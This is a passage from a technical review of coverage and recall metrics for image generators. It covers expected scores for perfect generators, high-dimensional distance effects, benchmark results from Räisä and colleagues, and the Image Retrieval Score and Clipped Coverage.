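| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.969 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 million | 50,000 | 0.18 |

The last row is for the full ImageNet training set and the usual number of generated images. An evaluator using these sample sizes could report a coverage of 0.18 for a flawless generator.

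A generator can also score above the expected value, for example by copying every reference image. Park and Kim report a coverage of 0.993 for the diffusion model ADM on photographs of bedrooms, using k = 5 and 50,000 images in each set. The expected score for a perfect generator is 0.969, and with samples that large the gap is too wide to be chance. The generated bedrooms may have been less spread out than the real ones, which can raise coverage in high-dimensional embeddings.

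Coverage also falls more slowly than the share of good images. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) considered a generator that makes some good images and some junk far from any real image. The junk covers no real images, so the expected score is that of a perfect generator whose sample is only as large as the number of good images. By the formula above, with k = 5 and equal numbers of real and generated images, a generator whose output is half junk still has an expected coverage of 0.87. Their score, Clipped Coverage, includes a correction that makes it fall in proportion to the share of good images.

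### Why improved recall needs a measured baseline

Improved recall has no such formula, because the spheres around generated images overlap in ways that depend on the shape of the distribution. Naeem and colleagues compared pairs of sets drawn from the same distribution and got clearly different values for Gaussian data and for embedded photographs of faces. With a fixed k, improved recall can stay far below 1 for identical distributions even as the samples grow without limit (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024, *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*).

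The evaluator therefore has to measure what a perfect generator would score, by taking two separate samples of real images and treating one as the generated set. The embedding, k and the sizes of both sets should match those in the later comparison with the generator. If real images score 0.75 against other real images and a generator scores 0.60, the generator is 0.15 below the achievable score, even though it is 0.40 below 1. Park and Kim's P-recall and scores with a fixed cut-off need a baseline measured in the same way.

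Measuring the baseline is useful even for coverage, because the formula assumes that every image is drawn independently, and real collections often contain near-duplicates such as mirrored copies or successive video frames. Near-duplicates within the reference set shrink each other's neighbourhoods, so a generated image is less likely to fall inside them. But if the evaluator splits the collection at random, many near-duplicates will end up on opposite sides and match each other, making the baseline too high. Keeping each group of near-duplicates on one side avoids this.

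### When one set surrounds the other

A score can give the right value for identical distributions and still give odd values when they differ slightly. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) shows this with two spheres that share a centre. The real points are spread evenly over the surface of one and the generated points over the surface of the other. If the radii differ, the surfaces do not touch, so recall should be zero. A practical score might stay above zero when the gap is small, but it should be about the same whether the generated sphere is slightly too large or slightly too small.

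In two dimensions, improved recall does roughly that. In high dimensions, it is close to 1 when the generated sphere is larger than the real one and close to 0 when the generated sphere is smaller, while coverage does the opposite.

Pythagoras's theorem explains the reversal. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Two random points on a sphere of radius R are therefore about 1.41R apart, and with any practical number of points, even the nearest neighbours are not much closer than that. For the same reason, a real point on a sphere of radius r and a generated point on a sphere of radius g are about √(r² + g²) apart. The table shows the case r = 1.

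| Radius of generated sphere | Distance from real to generated points | Neighbourhood radius of generated points | Neighbourhood radius of real points | Improved recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

In this idealised setting, a generator that made only one image, at the exact centre of the real ones, would have a coverage of 1. Its image would be at a distance of 1 from every real point, well inside that point's neighbourhood.

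Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved for spheres that improved recall tends to these extremes as the number of dimensions grows, as long as the number of points grows more slowly than exponentially. They conjecture that the effect is more general, and they found it in photographs too. When they changed the contrast of images of faces and everyday objects, extremely over-exposed versions always had higher improved recall than washed-out ones, although the underlying photographs were equally varied.

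Their remedy is symmetric recall, the lower of improved recall and coverage. It gives zero in both rows of the table because one of the two scores is always zero. But this works only if the generated points are outside the real ones everywhere or inside them everywhere. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) found in *GICDM* that symmetric recall fails when the data form two spherical modes and the generator makes one too large and the other too small. Suppose 60% of the real images are in the mode that the generator makes too large. Improved recall counts that 60% and coverage counts the other 40%, so symmetric recall is 0.4 when it should be zero. Counting only the images that both metrics count would give zero here.

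*GICDM* attributes the problem to hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional data for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. In a Gaussian cloud, the hubs are the points slightly nearer the centre, which are closer than average to the other points. Collecting more images does not remove hubs, because they come from the way density varies across the distribution. The paper's correction stretches distances in dense regions and shrinks them in sparse ones. In one test on bedroom photographs, a generated image lay in the neighbourhoods of 64 real images before the correction and 4 after. The correction works only with scores that already resist outliers among the real images.

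### How a rare mode can count in full

Sykes and colleagues think recall as defined in 2019 is a poor target for any score because it ignores how often a generator produces an image. A Gaussian's density is never exactly zero, so two Gaussians have a recall of 1 however far apart they are. They also give an example about precision that works for recall if we swap the sets. A generator of pure random noise has a recall of 1 for slightly noisy copies of a photograph of a dog, because noise could in principle produce any of them.

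Researchers often test a score by moving one Gaussian away from another and checking that the score falls. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* points out that the true recall does not change in this test. The score falls only because it estimates recall badly, and this error hides the fact that recall, as defined, is insensitive to the shift.

Improved recall can give full credit for a very rare mode. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images of pets, one of a cat and the rest of dogs. The cat's nearest generated neighbours are all dogs, so its sphere reaches the dogs. If cats and dogs are further apart in the embedding space than any two cats are, that sphere contains every real cat, and they all count as covered. Making more cats could lower the score, because with k = 3, four generated cats would have one another as nearest neighbours, and their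 spheres would shrink to the distances between them.

Coverage usually gives a single image less credit. When the real and generated sets are the same size and come from the same distribution, each generated image lies in the neighbourhoods of k real images on average. With k = 5, one typical generated cat would therefore cover about five real cats. That could be all the cats in a reference set that has only five, but would be 0.5% of them in a set that has a thousand. A generated cat that is a hub could cover many more.

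We can extend the coin-toss argument to modes that the generator makes too rarely. Suppose that in some region the generated images are ρ times as dense as the real ones. Each neighbour there is real with probability 1/(1 + ρ), so

$$\text{expected share of real images covered} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{(1+\rho)^k}$$

With k = 5, coverage is 87% for a mode that the generator produces half as often as it should, and 38% for one that it produces a tenth as often as it should. Coverage therefore responds only weakly to proportions. The calculation assumes that ρ is roughly constant within each image's neighbourhood, which is doubtful in high dimensions, where neighbourhoods are large.

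### Asking for more than one match

Cheema and Urner (2023), in *Precision Recall Cover*, make the required amount of coverage explicit. Their score, recall cover, draws a ball around each real image that is just large enough to hold a share β of the real distribution, and counts the image if the ball also holds at least a share α of the generated one:

$$\mathrm{RC}_{\alpha,\beta}(P,Q) = \Pr_{X\sim P}\bigl[\,Q(B_P(X,\beta)) \ge \alpha\,\bigr]$$

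Here P is the real distribution, Q the generated one, and B_P(X, β) the ball around X. With samples, the evaluator extends the ball to a certain real neighbour and requires a minimum number of generated images inside. Coverage is the special case that requires only one. In their experiments Cheema and Urner kept the required number at a third of the number of real neighbours, for example three generated images within reach of the ninth real neighbour. The same coin-toss argument shows how this version compares with coverage:

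| Density of generated images relative to real ones | Share covered: coverage, k = 5 | Share covered: recall cover, 3 within reach of the 9th |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One half | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One fifth | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| One tenth | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| One hundredth | 0.05 | Under 0.001 |

A perfect generator scores almost the same under both, but recall cover gives much less credit for a scarce mode.

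The formula also defines the quantity that the score is meant to estimate. Cheema and Urner say improved recall and coverage lack such a definition. They prove that with small enough α and β, recall cover comes arbitrarily close to recall in the 2019 sense, and that, given enough images, the sample version detects every region that the other distribution covers densely enough. But the second guarantee requires the number of matches to exceed 9(d + 1) ln(2m), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of images that have balls around them. For an Inception embedding and 50,000 images, that is more than 210,000 matches, over four times the number of images. The score may still work with fewer matches, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

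### Counting the shortfall in bits

*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) interprets coverage and recall cover through data compression. An efficient code gives common images short descriptions and rare ones long descriptions. If we describe real images with a code designed for the generator's output, we need extra bits for any image that the generator makes too rarely. When the real and generated sets are the same size, coverage approximately checks whether a real image needs at most log₂ k extra bits, or about 2.3 for k = 5. Equivalently, for k = 5, it checks whether generated images near that image are at least a fifth as dense as real ones. In practice the threshold is not sharp, as the table shows.

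A threshold ignores how badly an image fails. Fox and colleagues therefore propose recall cross-entropy, the average number of extra bits over all real images. It equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real distribution to the generated one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\left[\log\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\right]$$

If the real images are half cats and half dogs, a generator has a recall of 1 whether it makes 10% cats, 1% or 0.01%, but its recall cross-entropy rises from 0.74 bits to 2.3 and then 5.6.

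Recall entropy is a separate score meant to catch a generator that produces images from every mode but repeats a typical example of each. It compares how spread out the generated images are with how spread out the real ones are. Random noise is also spread out, so a high value means little unless precision is good too.

Both scores are hard to estimate from samples. The estimator takes the distance to the k-th neighbour, raises it to the power of the number of dimensions, and takes the logarithm. In a 2,048-dimensional embedding, increasing the distances from real to generated images by 1% would add about 29 bits. The scores may still rank generators correctly, but we can't take the number of bits literally.

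The precision-recall curve that Sajjadi and colleagues introduced in 2018 also reflects proportions. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) extended the curve to any pair of distributions and linked it to the error rates of a classifier that labels images as real or generated. For the generator that makes 90% dogs and 10% cats, the best simple rule is to label every dog generated and every cat real. This mislabels the 50% of real images that are dogs and the 10% of generated images that are cats. The two error rates add up to 0.6, which is the value of both precision and recall at the middle of the curve (λ = 1). This value is lower when the classifier can separate the two sets more easily.

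Estimating the whole curve from samples is difficult in high dimensions. Sykes and colleagues proved an error bound for one estimator that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of images and d the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes 2^(d+2) times as many images, or about 4,000 times as many in only ten dimensions.

### Treating the range itself as uncertain

P-recall, Park and Kim's graded score, deals with uncertainty about what the generator can produce. A finite sample is consistent with many possible ranges of output, so they estimate the probability that a randomly chosen range contains a given real image. The product in their formula is the probability that no generated image accounts for that real image.

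Multiplying is correct only if the contributions are independent, and the contributions of similar images are not. A generated image whose distance from a real image is half the shared radius gives that real image a score of 0.5. Ten copies of the generated image would raise the score to 0.999 if the radius stayed the same, although the nine extra copies add no variety. P-recall avoids the abrupt boundary of the earlier scores, but some kinds of repetition can raise it in a large sample.

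### What the proofs assume about the embedding

All these results concern distances between points and hold whatever the points represent. They apply to pictures only if embedding distance reflects differences in structure and content, an assumption that *GICDM* states. Park and Kim also acknowledge that their scores depend on the quality of the embedding, as do Fox and colleagues.

If the assumption fails, an imperfect generator can get the score that the formula predicts for a perfect one. Suppose an embedding model does not encode colour, and a generator reproduces all the variety of the cars in its training data except that it makes them all red. The embeddings of its cars have the same distribution as those of the real cars, so its expected coverage is 0.969, the same as if it had reproduced the colours too. Only experiments with images can show which differences an embedding model misses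 and whether people care about them.

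## Tests on artificial data with known answers

Researchers can test a coverage score without images. They choose two simple distributions, call one real and the other generated, draw points from each, and compute the score as if the points were embeddings. Because they chose both distributions, they know how well the generated one covers the real one and can check whether the score agrees.

The correct recall is known exactly for distributions with sharp edges. Under the 2019 definition, recall is 1 for any two Gaussians, so tests with Gaussians instead check that the metric behaves sensibly, scoring near 1 when the distributions are identical and near 0 when they hardly overlap.

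### The tests of 2020

Naeem and colleagues compared improved recall and coverage on Gaussians in 64 dimensions. The real points were centred on 0 in every dimension and the generated points on μ, which varied from −1 to 1. At μ = 0, where the distributions were identical, coverage was 0.97 but improved recall was only 0.67. Someone who expected a perfect generator to score 1 would wrongly conclude from the recall score that the generator missed a third of the data. Both scores fell as the centres moved apart.

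The team then added one outlier, at +1 in every dimension, to the generated points. Coverage hardly changed, but improved recall started to rise again once μ fell below −0.4, although the generated points were moving away from the real ones. This is the same problem as in the worked example on a line, but in 64 dimensions. When the generated points are centred on −1, the outlier is about 18 from a typical generated point but only about 11 from a typical real one. Its sphere has to be large enough to reach other generated points, so it also contains the real points, which are closer. Sykes and colleagues later ran similar tests and corrected this sensitivity to outliers by letting k grow with the number of points.

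Naeem and colleagues tested how coverage and improved recall respond to mode dropping, using a real distribution with ten Gaussian modes. They removed nine of the modes from the generated distribution in two ways. When they removed the modes one at a time, both scores fell gradually. When they thinned out all nine together, coverage still fell gradually, but improved recall did not fall until 90% of the generated points were in the remaining mode, and then dropped suddenly as the last of the other points disappeared.

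Improved recall gave the correct result under the 2019 definition, which ignores proportions, though Naeem and colleagues count this result against it. Coverage did better only if the score should also respond to under-representation.

Even then, coverage responds too weakly. *CADMA* describes a similar test with a numerical target. The researchers started with generated points divided evenly among seven modes and gradually moved them from six of the modes into the seventh, while the target fell linearly from 1 to 1/7. Coverage had an average error of 0.204, barely better than the 0.206 for improved recall. The coin-toss formula explains why coverage did so poorly. When the six modes have lost half of their points, coverage with k = 5 should still be about 0.89, while the target is 0.57. Recall cover, which requires several matches, had an average error of 0.088. The target is based on the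 assumption that a score should track proportions, as the paper's own proposed score does.

### A benchmark with programmed pass marks

Researchers who propose a new score usually test it on the few failures that it was designed to fix. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar instead collected the failures reported across the literature, turned each into a simple check, and added some checks of their own. They started from six requirements for a metric:

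- **Purpose:** it measures something of direct interest, gives interpretable information about how real and generated data differ, or stands in for something harder to measure, such as human judgement.
- **Hyperparameters:** it has few settings, and their effects are clear. The number of generated points counts as a setting, because the evaluator can always generate more.
- **Data:** it needs no more real data than the evaluator has. The benchmark puts the limit at 1,000 points.
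- **Bounds:** it has clear lowest and highest values and reaches them in practice.
- **Invariance:** it stays the same under changes that don't affect quality, such as a new unit of measurement.
- **Computation:** it runs in a reasonable time.

The checks covered six diversity metrics and the matching precision-type metrics. The diversity metrics were improved recall, coverage, recall cover, symmetric recall, P-recall and integrated β-recall, which trains its own embedding network on the real data. The 2018 precision-recall curve was left out because it is not a single number. A pair of topological scores was also left out because they had not finished comparing two sets of 1,000 two-dimensional points after 30 minutes. Improved recall and coverage took less than a tenth of a second.

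Each check varies one quantity, such as the distance between two Gaussians. A program averages the score over ten repeats and compares the resulting curve with a fixed rule. For the shifted Gaussians, the purpose criterion requires a roughly bell-shaped curve, with the score at least 0.2 higher at the centre than at either end. The bounds criterion requires a score within 0.05 of 1 at the centre and within 0.05 of 0 at the ends. This check runs in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and a metric must pass in all three. Most checks use 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points, far fewer than the 10,000 or 50,000 images common in practice.

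Some checks have two defensible answers. For example, a generated distribution much wider than the real one covers all the real data but puts few points where the real data is dense. In such cases, the benchmark accepts either a high or a low score, as long as the metric is consistent.

### What passed and what failed

The benchmark gives 30 verdicts on each metric. No diversity metric passed even half of them.

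| Metric | Purpose (14) | Bounds (13) | Hyperparameters and data (2) | Invariance (1) | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved recall | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Recall cover | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Symmetric recall | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| P-recall | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Integrated β-recall | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Improved recall and coverage passed equally many checks on purpose, but not the same ones:

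| Check | Improved recall: purpose | Coverage: purpose | Improved recall: bounds | Coverage: bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted Gaussian | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Shifted Gaussian with an outlier | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Modes dropped one at a time | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Modes dropped together | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Modes dropped, then invented | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
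| Two modes merged into one | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| One sphere inside another | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| One differing dimension among many | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The outlier and simultaneous-dropping results agree with those from 2020. Improved recall stays well below 1 even for identical distributions, as its 0.67 in the 2020 test showed, and this probably also explains several of its failures on bounds. The previous section explains why both scores fail when one sphere is inside another.

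Coverage narrowly failed the check with invented modes. The real data have five modes. The generated data start with one of these, add the other four in turn, and then add five that don't exist in the real data, while the number of generated points stays at 1,000. To pass the purpose criterion, the score must end no more than 0.1 below its peak. With all ten modes, only half of the generated points fall in the real modes, so by the coin-toss formula coverage should fall by 0.100, from 0.969 to 0.869. This is almost exactly the limit, so coverage may have failed by chance.

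Salvy and colleagues argue that the criterion is wrong for scores that respond to density. If half of the generator's output falls in invented modes, the real modes appear half as often as they should, and such a score should fall. Their own score, Clipped Coverage, also failed the check, so they had a stake in this, but their argument is sound. The benchmark accepts two answers in some other checks and could have done so here.

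All six metrics failed the purpose part of the check labelled "mode collapse", which uses the term differently from most of the literature. The real data have two modes, and the generator produces one wide Gaussian that spans both. To pass, a metric must either stay flat to within 0.05 or fall by at least 0.2 as the modes move apart. By the coin-toss formula, coverage should fall by about 0.11 in one dimension, which meets neither condition. In 64 dimensions at the widest separation, typical generated points are about 58 from one another but only about 46 from the real ones. The spheres around the generated points therefore include most of the real points, and improved recall should rise instead of staying flat.

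Results close to a limit can change from one run to the next. When Salvy and colleagues reran the benchmark with the original code, seven of the 360 verdicts on the original twelve metrics changed, and improved recall lost two of its nine passes. The code derived its random seeds from a Python function whose output changes between sessions. Salvy and colleagues also consider the 0.05 margin too narrow, since Clipped Coverage failed one check with a score of 0.947 where 0.95 would have passed. Small differences between the totals in the table above therefore mean little, but rerunning the benchmark would not turn most of the failures into passes.

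### One difference among a thousand

In the check with one differing dimension, the real and generated points follow Gaussian distributions whose centres are 6 apart in that dimension. The two sets barely overlap, so every metric should give a score close to 0. The benchmark then adds as many as 1,000 dimensions in which the two distributions are identical.

Squared straight-line distance is the sum of the squared differences in each dimension. Two points from the same Gaussian have an average squared distance of 2 per dimension. For a real and a generated point, the gap of 6 between their Gaussians adds 36.

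| Identical dimensions | Typical distance within a set | Typical distance between the sets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 216% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 62% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 1% |

With 1,000 identical dimensions, squared distances vary randomly by about 90 between pairs, which hides the extra 36 from the one dimension that differs. A real point's nearest neighbours are then about as likely to be generated as real, so coverage is close to what a perfect generator would get. All six metrics failed the purpose criterion. Integrated β-recall came closest to passing, which Räisä and colleagues attribute to its embedding network learning to emphasise the dimension that differs.

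An image generator could fail in a similar way. Suppose a model reproduces its training photographs well but never generates anyone wearing glasses. If glasses affect only a few of the 2,048 numbers in an embedding, and the others vary with pose, lighting and background, a generated face without glasses may lie well within the neighbourhood of a real face with them. How often this happens depends on the embedding model, since one visible feature may affect many numbers.

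### Scores that change with the sample size

In two further checks, the real points fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the generated points fill an identical cube shifted equally along every axis. The cubes overlap in a fifth of their volume, so the correct recall is exactly 0.2. One check varies the size of both sets together from 100 to 10,000 points, and the other varies only the generated set. All six diversity metrics failed both checks because they neither came close enough to 0.2 nor stabilized after 1,000 points.

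Missing the value of 0.2 is not a serious flaw in a score meant for images. In 64 dimensions, a shift of only 0.025 along each axis reduces the overlap to a fifth. A real point is outside the generated cube if any of its 64 coordinates is out of range, and 80% of the points have at least one that is. But each of those coordinates is out of range by at most 0.025, while two random points in the cube are typically about 3.3 apart. Every coverage score has to accept near matches, and any rule that does would count almost all of these points as covered.

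The drift is a bigger problem. To pass, a score could change by no more than 0.05 between 1,000 and 10,000 points, but many were still changing at around 10,000. When k is fixed, adding points brings neighbours closer and shrinks every neighbourhood, so fewer near misses count as matches. In d dimensions, the radius shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$N^{-1/d}$$

where N is the number of points. Ten times as many points shrink the radius by 90% in one dimension, 25% in eight and under 4% in 64. In eight dimensions, halving the radius takes 256 times as many points. The score can therefore drift slowly over any range of sample sizes that an evaluator could afford.

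More data may also fail to fix other problems. When Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed repeated their two-sphere test with more points, improved recall and coverage became less lopsided in 16 dimensions but showed no visible change above 64.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that improved recall, like FID, was only "weakly affected" by the number of samples. But Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) found in *M3-Score* that FID itself changed by a factor of about 2.5 over a twentyfold range of sample sizes. They also imitated mode dropping by removing progressively more images from a set of generated brain scans. Coverage fell, as it should, but improved recall rose, whichever of the embedding network's twelve layers they used. The spheres grew because there were fewer distinct images, as in the StyleGAN test with repeated faces. An evaluator who generates fewer images may therefore get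 a higher improved recall.

Random sampling also affects improved recall more than coverage. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 250 evaluations against the same 50,000 ImageNet training images, with 50,000 newly generated images for each random seed. If every real image were an independent yes-or-no trial, improved recall would have a standard deviation of about 0.0021. The measured standard deviation was 0.0044, with a mean recall of 0.314. For coverage, the measured standard deviation was 0.0016, slightly below the expected 0.0019.

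Coverage uses the same neighbourhoods for every new sample, but improved recall uses new spheres each time, and one large sphere can add or remove many real images from the count at once. Improved recall is therefore only as precise as a test on about 11,000 independent images, and a gap of 0.01 in improved recall between two generators could easily be due to chance.

### Can a score say that a generator is good?

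Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics they tested supports absolute judgements, meaning judgements of whether a generator is good rather than which of several is best. For example, one precision-type metric could reach at most about 0.5 in 64 dimensions, but in fewer dimensions a value of 0.5 indicated bad data. A company deciding whether to use synthetic data needs an absolute judgement, because the best of several generators may still be poor.

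A baseline measured on real images solves the problem of a metric whose maximum score is low. It does not help when a metric gives high scores to distributions that hardly overlap, as in the checks with spheres and with one differing dimension, so a generator can match the baseline and still miss something important.

The paper turns its results into a checklist for people planning an evaluation. This is its advice on diversity metrics:

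| Question | Advice |
|---|---|
| Do you need an absolute judgement? | No tested metric is suitable |
| Does the size of your evaluation set depend on how you prepared the data? | Find out how the metric changes with size |
| Is detecting dropped, collapsed or invented modes important? | Prefer P-recall |
| Is robustness to outliers important? | Avoid improved recall |
| Do you need to find a difference in one dimension among many? | No tested metric is suitable |
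| Do you need to tell rounded numbers from continuous ones? | No tested metric is suitable |
| Do you need to tell apart distributions on surfaces close together? | Prefer symmetric recall |
| Could one distribution surround the other in a complex shape? | Prefer integrated β-recall |

If several metrics remain, the paper recommends computing all of them to see whether they agree. The recommendation of P-recall calls for some caution because P-recall passed all three checks on dropped modes for purpose but none for bounds. It may therefore show which of two generators drops more modes without showing how much either one drops. The question about rounded numbers concerns tabular data and rarely matters for images.

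### Objections to the benchmark

Räisä and colleagues consider the objection that their distributions are too simple to represent real data. They reply that simple distributions isolate one problem at a time and have a known right answer, and that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The first point is convincing, and it is enough to prove that these metrics can fail. The second is weaker because many of the checks spread the points equally in all directions, whereas the embeddings of photographs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. This can make distances behave as they would in a space with fewer dimensions. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often the metrics fail on photographs. It may even make them look better than they are, because it skips the embedding step and so can't reveal differences between images that an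 embedding model misses.

Another objection is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. The paper argues that a critic would have to discard a great many checks before any metric passed the rest. This largely holds up. Without the two checks meant for tables, the two with cubes and the disputed one with invented modes, coverage still fails five of the remaining nine purpose checks. Improved recall fails six, or five if we accept its result when modes fade together. But the number of failed checks overstates the number of separate flaws, because the checks with spheres, merged modes and one differing dimension all depend on how straight-line distances behave in high dimensions.

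The paper agrees that an imperfect metric can still be useful. It does not require a new metric to pass every check, only that users know which failures could affect them. Its claim that all the metrics are flawed is therefore less damaging than it sounds. In the plain shifted-Gaussian check, all six metrics correctly gave lower scores as the generated distribution moved away from the real one. This result gives some support for using them to rank similar generators with the same embedding, settings and sample sizes. The ranking becomes doubtful when the generators differ in how many outliers they produce or how widely their images spread, because either difference can raise a score without any gain in coverage.

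## Tests on real photographs with known gaps

Tests on artificial points skip the embedding step. To include it, researchers split a collection of real photographs into two sets and treat one as a generator's output. They then damage that set, usually by removing whole classes or swapping some photographs for junk. Because they chose the damage, they know what a coverage score should be.

If 200 of 1,000 equally common classes are missing, the right score is 0.8 under any of the definitions so far. If classes become scarce without disappearing, recall in the 2019 sense should stay at 1, but a score meant to reflect proportions should fall. This section covers the Image Retrieval Score, Clipped Coverage and CADMA, which are all meant to reflect proportions.

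The size of the damaged set can distort the result. Removing photographs without replacing them lowers coverage simply because the set is smaller, but it can raise the improved recall metric. In a test on brain scans, Nishankar and colleagues found that improved recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 as they removed 80% of the generated set. They also limited near-duplicates, such as neighbouring slices of one brain, by taking reference slices from each patient in turn.

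### Counting which training images the generator hits

Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the Image Retrieval Score in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*. For each generated image, the evaluator finds the closest training image in the embedding space and marks that training image as a hit. The raw score is the number of distinct training images hit, divided by the size of the training set. The calculation uses no radius and no k.

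Even a generator that had memorised its whole training set and replayed it at random would not hit every image, because it would repeat some before reaching others. Probability textbooks call this the coupon-collector problem, after people who try to complete a set of coupons from random packets. With N training images, one draw misses a particular image with probability 1 − 1/N. After n draws, the expected share of images hit is

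$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^n \approx 1-e^{-n/N}$$

When n = N, this share is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. It rises to 86% with twice as many draws and 99.75% with six times as many. The usual 50,000 generated images would hit under 4% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

The metric therefore works backwards from the number of hits. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, and 1,000 generated images hit only 432 of them instead of the expected 632. A generator that could reach only 500 training images would hit about 500 × (1 − e⁻²) = 432, so the estimate is 500 out of 1,000, or 0.5. In general, if a generator draws evenly from s training images, the probability that n draws hit exactly K of them is

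$$P(K) = \frac{S(n,K)\, s!}{(s-K)!\; s^n}$$

where S(n, K) is the number of ways to divide n draws into K non-empty groups. The evaluator picks the s that makes the observed K most likely, and the same formula gives a confidence interval.

The diversity estimate depends entirely on repeats. With 50,000 draws from ImageNet, perfect replay would produce about 960 repeats, and a generator confined to 80% of the training images would produce about 1,200. The number of distinct hits would differ by only about 0.5%. A very narrow generator produces repeats early, however. In a simulation with 800 training images, Dombrowski and colleagues could reject a low-diversity generator after 60 samples. Estimates for moderately diverse generators became reliable only once the sample reached about a tenth of the training set, which for ImageNet would be 128,000 images.

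Because the estimate depends on so few repeats, anything else that causes repeats, such as uneven output, looks like missing variety. Suppose a generator can reach all 1,000 training images but draws 90% of its output from half of them. After 1,000 draws it would hit about 508 of them, and the formula would put its range at 0.64. Dombrowski and colleagues interpret the estimate as the share the generator would reach with unlimited samples, and so conclude that no generator they tested reproduces more than 77% of its training data's variety. That interpretation is correct only if the generator draws evenly from everything it can reach.

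### Why real photographs hit fewer than the formula predicts

The coupon-collector model describes a generator that copies. A perfect generator would make new images, and these would not hit the training images evenly. A training image in a crowded region is the closest match for only a narrow range of new images, while one with more room around it is the closest match for a wider range. We can calculate the effect for random points on a line. With as many new points as training points, the expected share of hits is

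$$1-\frac{1}{(1+\tfrac{1}{2})^2} \approx 0.56$$

instead of 0.63, although nothing is missing. In high dimensions, hubs should make the hits less even still.

Held-out photographs fall further short of the formula's prediction. With two held-out ImageNet photographs per training photograph, the formula predicts 86%, but Dombrowski and colleagues measured shares of 41% to 71% by straight-line distance, depending on the embedding model. They attribute this shortfall to the embedding models, but the calculation on a line suggests that some of it would remain even with a perfect embedding model.

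They correct for the shortfall by computing the same estimate for held-out real images and dividing by it. One test used a collection of 7,465 heart ultrasound videos and a network trained to recognise which video a frame came from. The network matched 1,277 frames from real held-out videos to 1,159 different training videos, which gives an estimate of 86%, with an interval from 75% to 100%. It matched synthetic frames to only 692, for an estimate of 12.3%. The corrected score is 12.3/86, or about 14%. The wide interval on the real data makes the corrected score uncertain too, and the score can exceed 1 if the generated images happen to spread more evenly than the held-out ones.

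The Image Retrieval Score has no distance limit, so every generated image counts as a match for some real image. In the worked example on a line, the stray image at 7 is closest to the real image at 10 and would mark it as a hit, raising the raw score from 3/6 to 4/6. This error is smaller than that of improved recall, which rose to 6/6, because each generated image can hit only one real image. But a generator that produces varied but unrealistic images could still get many hits.

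### Removing classes from ImageNet

To test the score, Dombrowski and colleagues took 500 training photographs, 100 reference photographs and 100 test photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used the reference photographs as the baseline and the test photographs in place of a generator's output. They then removed more and more classes from the test set.

The corrected Image Retrieval Score rose almost linearly with the share of classes that remained. It was slightly too high in the middle of the range, which Dombrowski and colleagues attribute to ambiguous labels. It reached 1 when all the classes were present, while improved recall levelled off near 0.8 and coverage near 0.97. Coverage was also far too high when few classes remained.

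The values with all classes present are weak evidence for the new score. Dividing by a baseline from similar photographs guarantees a result near 1 when nothing is missing, and the same correction would raise improved recall from 0.8 to 1. Coverage's 0.97 is the expected score of a perfect generator.

If every neighbourhood contained only images of its own class, coverage would fall in proportion to the number of classes remaining. Over the rest of the curve it stayed higher than that, so photographs from the remaining classes must have landed in the neighbourhoods of photographs from missing ones. This happens easily in ImageNet because more than a hundred of its classes are dog breeds.

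Improved recall has a similar problem, and dividing by a baseline score does not fix it. When Vashist and colleagues cut ImageNet from 1,000 classes to 100, improved recall fell only from 0.711 to 0.362. The ratio of the second score to the first is 0.51, although only a tenth of the classes remained.

### Clipped Coverage: counting matches up to k

Clipped Coverage, the score that Salvy and colleagues propose, uses the same neighbourhoods as coverage but counts the generated images in each one. A perfect generator with an equal sample size would put about k images in a neighbourhood on average. The evaluator divides the count by k and caps the result at 1:

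$$\text{raw score} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\min\left(\frac{\#\{g\in G:\ \lVert x-g\rVert\le r_k(x)\}}{k},\ 1\right)$$

Without the cap, a real image with fifty generated neighbours could make up for nine that had none.

The raw score is below 1 even for a perfect generator. Some neighbourhoods contain more than k generated images by chance and others fewer, and the cap prevents the surplus in one from offsetting the shortage in another. Salvy and colleagues derived the exact expected value for any k and any sample sizes, then repeated the calculation for generators that make some share of junk. To calibrate a raw score, the evaluator looks up the share of good images that would produce it.

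The following values come from extending the coin-toss argument to counts, with k = 5 and large sets of equal size:
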